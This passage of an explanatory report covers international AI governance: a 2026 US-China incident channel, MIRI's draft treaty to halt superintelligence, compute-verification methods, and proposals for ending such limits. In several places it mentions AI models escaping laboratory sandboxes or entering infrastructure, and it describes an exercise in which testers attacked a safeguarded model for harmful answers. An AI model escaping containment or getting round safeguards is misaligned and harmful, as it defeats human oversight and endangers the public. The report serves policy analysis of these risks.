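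A working channel could also make later agreements easier, because officials who have handled a real incident together will know what evidence the other side finds convincing. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship. Anything more ambitious, such as a coalition against superintelligence led by the United States and China, would need the same contacts.

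The case against the alert channel is that an alert arrives after the failure. The channel does not reduce the number of programmes or the chance that one of them fails, and a quick explanation is little help if the escaped model cannot be stopped. It also leaves out other countries. If a model attacked a hospital in Kenya, for example, that would not obviously be a matter for Washington and Beijing to discuss on it.

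Critics can add that the channel gives both presidents something to announce while development goes on as before. According to a CNN analysis of the September summit, summarised by the Greek site Newsbomb, a more serious agreement might include restrictions on AI development or mutual transparency between the American and Chinese industries, but the summit produced neither.

The Cold War gives some support to each side. The hotline did not stop the arms race, and by most estimates the Soviet stockpile more than tripled between 1963 and the first limits on missile launchers in 1972. But it did not prevent limits either. In August 1963, less than two months after the hotline memorandum, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They had been negotiating on tests for years, whereas Washington and Beijing have not begun to negotiate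 limits on AI.

The channel could have replaced real limits only if a government had been ready to accept them, and there is no sign that either was. The criticism would be much stronger if one of them refused to discuss limits because a channel already existed. Kratsios has come fairly close to this by accepting dialogue only if it does not lead to global governance.

The channel is worth having, but the two governments could make it much more useful without limiting their programmes. Each could name an office that answers at any hour, and both could agree to report any case in which one country's model enters the other's critical infrastructure without permission. They could also follow the 1971 duty to make the weapon harmless by promising to shut down the agents and help the victim remove them. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects may matter even more, because it is the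 only part of the talks that could prevent an escape.

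## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and its verification rules

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a far more ambitious plan than an incident channel. It is a complete draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty is missing, but their draft includes limits, deadlines and inspection powers, so it gives a good idea of what containment in the wide sense would involve.

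### The premise

Nobody can reliably set or check a model's goals, so Scher and colleagues fear that a system far more capable than people could pursue goals incompatible with human survival. They think developers are not on course to solve this problem, called alignment, before somebody builds superintelligence. Engineers usually learn from failures, but people might not survive the first failure of a superintelligence.

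The argument for a halt does not require governments to be certain that AI will cause catastrophe. According to the paper, many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and regulators accept nothing close to that risk from a nuclear power station. The paper also calls for the halt to begin early, because once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, inspectors have to control what people run as well as what they train, which is more intrusive.

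The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would only have to show how much computation went into a model, whereas under the Biological Weapons Convention an accuser has to show what a laboratory was for.

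### The training limits

The duties depend on the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run.

| Training run | Duty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval necessary |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report in advance, open the code and data to inspectors, obtain written approval |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

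The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is slightly below what developers used to train near-frontier models in mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by then. Developers had published the weights of many of them, and no treaty can recall those copies. The draft therefore lets people keep running old models and restricts only how much further they may train them.

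In the middle band, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run before it starts. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical staff can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. They can also exempt work they consider safe, such as medical software or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴.

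These rules deal mainly with training, but the incidents of 2026 involved models that were already running. A company could obey every training limit and still test an old model in an insecure sandbox, so a halt would also need separate rules requiring companies to isolate their models.

### Who would decide

An Executive Council governs the coalition. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and each can veto any decision. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a director-general, whom the Council appoints for four years. The director-general can change a compute limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Such a change takes effect much faster than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol.

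Other members have little say. They can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. If Kenya or Norway ratified the treaty, it would be bound by whatever the United States and China later negotiated. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where frontier developers are and keeps decisions quick. It would probably also keep many countries from ratifying.

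### Finding and counting the chips

A limit on computation depends on control of the chips that perform it. The draft measures chips in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second in a common number format. Any connected group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely.

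The number 16 comes from calculating the operations in a training run, which equal the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed actually used, and the duration. With a faster number format and 50 per cent use, each H100 completes about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The table gives the resulting times and the dates by which authorities are expected to have found clusters of each size, according to the draft's appendix.

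| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips would therefore have to run them for two years to exceed the upper limit. The timetable is flawed, however, because Article V gives countries 120 days to locate and register every covered cluster, while the appendix expects this to take two years for the smallest ones. Many honest governments would be in breach for most of that time.

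After registration, countries update their lists every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, because otherwise a country could report chips as scrap and repair them elsewhere.

Authorities would find large data centres through satellite images and electricity use. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, because their power lines look much like a data centre's. To find smaller clusters, authorities would rely on sales records, interviews and informers. According to the proposal, detection may become quite difficult below 100 chips.

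New chips are easier to track because few companies make them or the equipment they require. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, which would also need monitoring. Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent inspections. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already admits the IAEA under an arrangement with the United States.

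Chips already sold are the harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could complete a forbidden training run in an afternoon.

### How an inspector would check a data centre

Like the draft treaty, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger, so inspectors mainly look for large runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into checking that declared computing follows the rules and making sure there is no undeclared computing.

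Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s and claims it uses them only to run an old chatbot. The inspector first compares the serial numbers of the chips in the building with the register and the manufacturer's sales records, because a missing chip might be running somewhere else.

The company then declares each job the chips have done, including the model, code and data. These are trade secrets, so they go into a secured computer that both sides have examined. The inspector's programs can analyse everything inside, but the computer releases only a small result, such as "compliant".

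The inspector then uses metered power consumption to estimate how many operations the chips performed, and subtracts the operations that the declared jobs required. The remainder roughly corresponds to the IAEA's "material unaccounted for". Even a small remainder matters. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips perform about 9 × 10²³ operations a day. If 5 per cent of those are unexplained, a hidden job could reach 10²⁴ operations in 23 days. In a centre with 100,000 chips, it would take just over two days.

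To check the declarations, the inspector picks some jobs at random and reruns parts of them on computers she trusts. If a job ran a chatbot, the rerun should produce the same answers. But the same model can give slightly different results on different runs, so engineers have to control this variation before a mismatch can show that a declaration is false. The company might also design fake jobs that appear to need a lot of computing power and pass the test.

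With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. An inspector could therefore also look for signs of training in the traffic on the cables between chips, or require cables too slow for large-scale training.

If the centre declares a permitted training run instead, the inspector reads the code, checks the methods against the approved list and tracks the number of operations. If she is not sufficiently assured in either case, Article VII requires the company to switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. The draft thus deals with immature technology by placing the burden of proof on the operator, which could be costly if many centres failed the check.

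These measures cover only the declared building. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose the weakest part of the system. If inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a secret data centre only three times in ten, the cheater will build the secret centre. The cheating condition should then use the 30 per cent detection rate, however good the meters are.

### What was ready and what was missing

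Inspectors can already count chips, seal rooms, install cameras and switch machines off. Countries could also set up whistleblower programmes and conduct interviews without new technology, and they already spy on each other. But a secret project with a few loyal employees might have no informer, and a state may distrust evidence from a rival's intelligence service.

The technical methods were much less mature when Baker and colleagues assessed them in July 2025. Chip companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, had introduced or announced features that let outsiders test data without seeing it, and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried one version in a pilot with Anthropic. But the researchers expected capable attackers could break the existing features. Engineers still had to design or choose suitable devices for the cables, learn to recognise a computing job from its power use, and build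 computers that two rival states would both trust. Some of this work may have progressed since.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring inside the chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. Until then, their plan depends on inspectors permanently on site. Governments could fund the missing research before they agree on any limit, and that research would be useful for almost every kind of AI treaty.

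### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

A cap on operations limits ability only as long as developers need the same number of operations for the same ability. If better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor g each year, then after t years a cap C permits what once took

C × gᵗ

Over three years, the effective compute allowed under the cap grows by a factor of 3³ = 27 if g = 3, or 6³ = 216 if g = 6. Even at the slower rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year while staying within the draft's limit.

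| Yearly gain g | What 10²⁴ operations achieve after three years | Cap that would hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | what once took 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 | what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6 | what once took 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | what once took 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |

The last column is more troubling for inspectors. The technical body could lower the cap every year, but at g = 6 the cap would have to fall below 10²² within three years, into the range where nobody has to report anything. A cluster of 16 undeclared chips would reach the new cap in three and a half days. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually for home computers.

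Nobody knows g well. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a 2024 study, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct comparison between models and the earlier ones they matched with less computation. The computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper has few examples and calls the method quite unreliable.

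Other evidence suggests slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total gain over about a decade at 3,360 times, compared with 22,000 in an earlier estimate. That averages to a factor of about 2.3 a year instead of 2.7. The gain also depends on scale, and could be as little as 20 times over the whole period for tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ operations. A low cap might therefore weaken more slowly than frontier figures suggest, though the evidence is weak because 10¹⁶ is so far below 10²⁴.

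Progress can also jump suddenly, which a yearly average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own, which is nearly two years' progress at g = 3. If somebody made a similar discovery during a halt, the cap might be too high before the technical body heard about it.

### Restricting research

The draft therefore also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body sorts such work into "controlled" research, which scientists may do under monitoring, and "banned" research, which countries may not fund, host, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance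 general abilities.

Monitoring research is harder than counting chips. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors in certain organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a new approach unnoticed.

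The paper cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Courts never settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. A less coercive precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work. Paying AI researchers to work on something else would probably meet less resistance than threatening them.

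The cap and the research ban depend on each other. Without the ban, the cap would soon stop limiting AI abilities, but the ban is also the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to verify. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can hold back a given ability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms both improve. They see verification mainly as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. On that view, a halt could delay new abilities by some years, but planning to hold them back for several decades would be unrealistic.

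### Violators, outsiders and states that leave

A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the member can request a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The accused country must grant access within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection, and the Council can order up to 20 of these inspections a year in one country. The Council can also demand extra monitoring, require a violator to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

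Countries outside the treaty get no AI chips or chip-making machines, with few exceptions. They can still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors watch how they use it. These restrictions give them a reason to join, much like the trade limits of the Montreal Protocol.

If pressure fails, Article XII allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be a last resort, proportionate and limited to stopping the development of superintelligence. The attacker publishes its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and other members promise not to retaliate.

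A challenge inspection needs the consent of both Council members, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own sites. But any member with "credible evidence" may begin a Protective Action without a prior vote, and the Council reviews it afterwards. A country that cannot get a building inspected may therefore still have a legal argument for bombing it. Drafters could correct this by allowing either Council member to order an inspection alone.

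The legal argument for striking countries that have not signed is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which mentions an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it permits force before one occurs. These countries never agreed to accept a strike without retaliating, and if one had nuclear weapons, a strike could start the kind of disaster the treaty is supposed to prevent.

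A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. This corrects a weakness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let North Korea leave with its plutonium. The rule would still be hard to enforce, because a government that leaves to get more capable AI is unlikely to surrender its chips. With 100,000 of them, it could pass the training limit in three hours. The commentary mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

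### Objections to the halt

The treaty's premise is its most disputed part. Scher and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI better than humans at every task would have an extremely bad outcome. The other respondents put the chance lower, and the survey records opinions rather than measuring the risk. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance is intolerable.

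That answer holds only if the halt removes more risk than it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt would halve the risk of extinction but create a 1 per cent risk of a great-power war. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, the halt removes five percentage points of risk and adds one, while for someone who puts it at 0.5 per cent, the halt removes only a quarter of a point and still adds one. Two people who reason carefully can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same treaty because their initial estimates of the extinction risk differ.

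The preamble makes agreement even harder because it has the parties declare their alarm that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people". A softer preamble, closer to the cautious wording of the 1985 ozone convention, would not weaken enforcement and would let countries sign for other reasons, such as fear of unemployment or of a rival's military AI.

Countries outside the coalition could undo its work. The authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China paused together, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in almost every other country through trade, security guarantees and pressure. This is plausible while a few companies control the supply of chips, but less so if a country can build its own chips or needs far fewer of them.

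Secret sites inside member countries are a similar worry. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only about 0.7 megawatts, and the authors are unsure whether inspectors could find it. It could pass the cautious limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, but a run of 10²⁶ on the same chips would take more than three years. A small secret site is therefore a moderate danger as long as algorithms don't improve, so the treaty again depends on its research ban.

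Critics also fear that the governing body would abuse its power. The treaty would put chips under permanent surveillance, let officials decide which ideas scientists may publish, and give two governments a veto over everyone else. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They also reply that having no treaty would be worse, because superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the world. That argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence soon, since anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

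The paper admits that a halt would mean forgoing useful abilities. Existing models would remain available, and developers could still build specialised systems for medicine or industry, but not the general-purpose model that might have sped up research in all these fields. If the premise is right, a halt only delays those gains, though people who fall ill in the meantime would not get them.

No leading government supports anything like this treaty, so the paper describes a path in stages, starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but neither government has described it as a step towards limits.

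### How the halt would end

The draft has unlimited duration, and its articles set no condition for lifting the limits, so a government that joined would not know what it had to achieve to end them. The accompanying paper only mentions possible conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a single, internationally monitored AI project.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied this gap and found that none of the comparable agreements he reviewed, on nuclear weapons, warships, germs, ozone and climate, specifies when it will end because it has achieved its goal. They mostly regulate how an unhappy member may leave. Finke argues that a good ending condition should, in order of importance, track the real risk, leave countries enough freedom, be easy to verify and have precedents.

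No single condition does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and developers can prepare to race as soon as it passes. The absence of accidents is weak evidence of safety, because the models in use during a halt are less capable than those that would follow, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could deliberately cause an accident. A single global project would need unusual cooperation, and any essential country could block it by refusing to join.

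Progress in safety is the ending condition that tracks the risk best, but it is hard to define. One possible test is whether attackers can make a model give harmful answers. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had made the first result its ending condition would have lifted its limits too early.

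Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for the first five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The parties could also raise the cap in steps.

The two plans differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can keep the halt in place forever, because both must agree to loosen it. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants the limits to end can reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend the limits. The MIRI rule suits someone who thinks a mistake would be fatal, while Finke's suits someone who fears a permanent ban. Being able to end the limits this way makes governments more likely to sign Finke's plan, but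 it also means the plan offers less protection.

Finke would also allow members to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre has taken so far. The notice period is meant to let members respond if an outsider starts building one. It gives much less protection against a departing member that already has data centres.

### A cap from 2023 and a rule that permits development

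Miotti proposed the same upper limit of 10²⁴ operations two years before MIRI. His treaty is shorter and in one way stricter, because it forbids possessing and using models above the cap as well as training them. This would have affected few models in 2023, but by mid-2025 it would have outlawed between 50 and 100, including some whose weights anyone could download.

Each country would regulate its own developers' runs of 10²¹ operations or more, for instance by requiring outside audits and good protection against theft, and no foreign inspector would have to approve them. Miotti expected algorithms to improve, so the parties would meet in Geneva every year to review the cap, but he did not restrict research. The parties would still have to negotiate an international agency, which could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.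 The cap at least has a condition for ending, though the agency would be judging its own ability.

Baker and colleagues describe a milder rule as an example of what their methods could verify, not as a draft treaty. Developers could train models of any size, but each frontier model would have to be tested for how much it helps people make weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and pass further tests before releasing the model widely.

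| | MIRI draft, 2025 | Compute cap, 2023 | Tests before release, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Older models above 10²⁴ | Allowed, with limited further training | Forbidden | Not addressed in the example |
| Answer to better algorithms | Research limits and an adjustable cap | Yearly review of the cap | Tests of the model itself |
| End of the limits | No condition in the text | Agency has compelling evidence of safety | Decided model by model |

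A rule based on what a model can do gives up few of AI's benefits and does not weaken as algorithms improve. Governments would also find it easier to accept than a halt. Inspectors would still have much of the same work, such as finding out which models exist and confirming that the model tested is the one the company releases.

However, the rule depends on tests that can miss an ability, and like the testing demanded in the Finnish-Norwegian Call, it applies too late to stop a model from escaping the laboratory. Drafters could add a duty to isolate new models from the start. This would cover much of what the scientists asked for in October 2026 without limiting how capable a model may become. Someone who accepts MIRI's premise would still reject the combination, because a superintelligence might escape any sandbox people can build.
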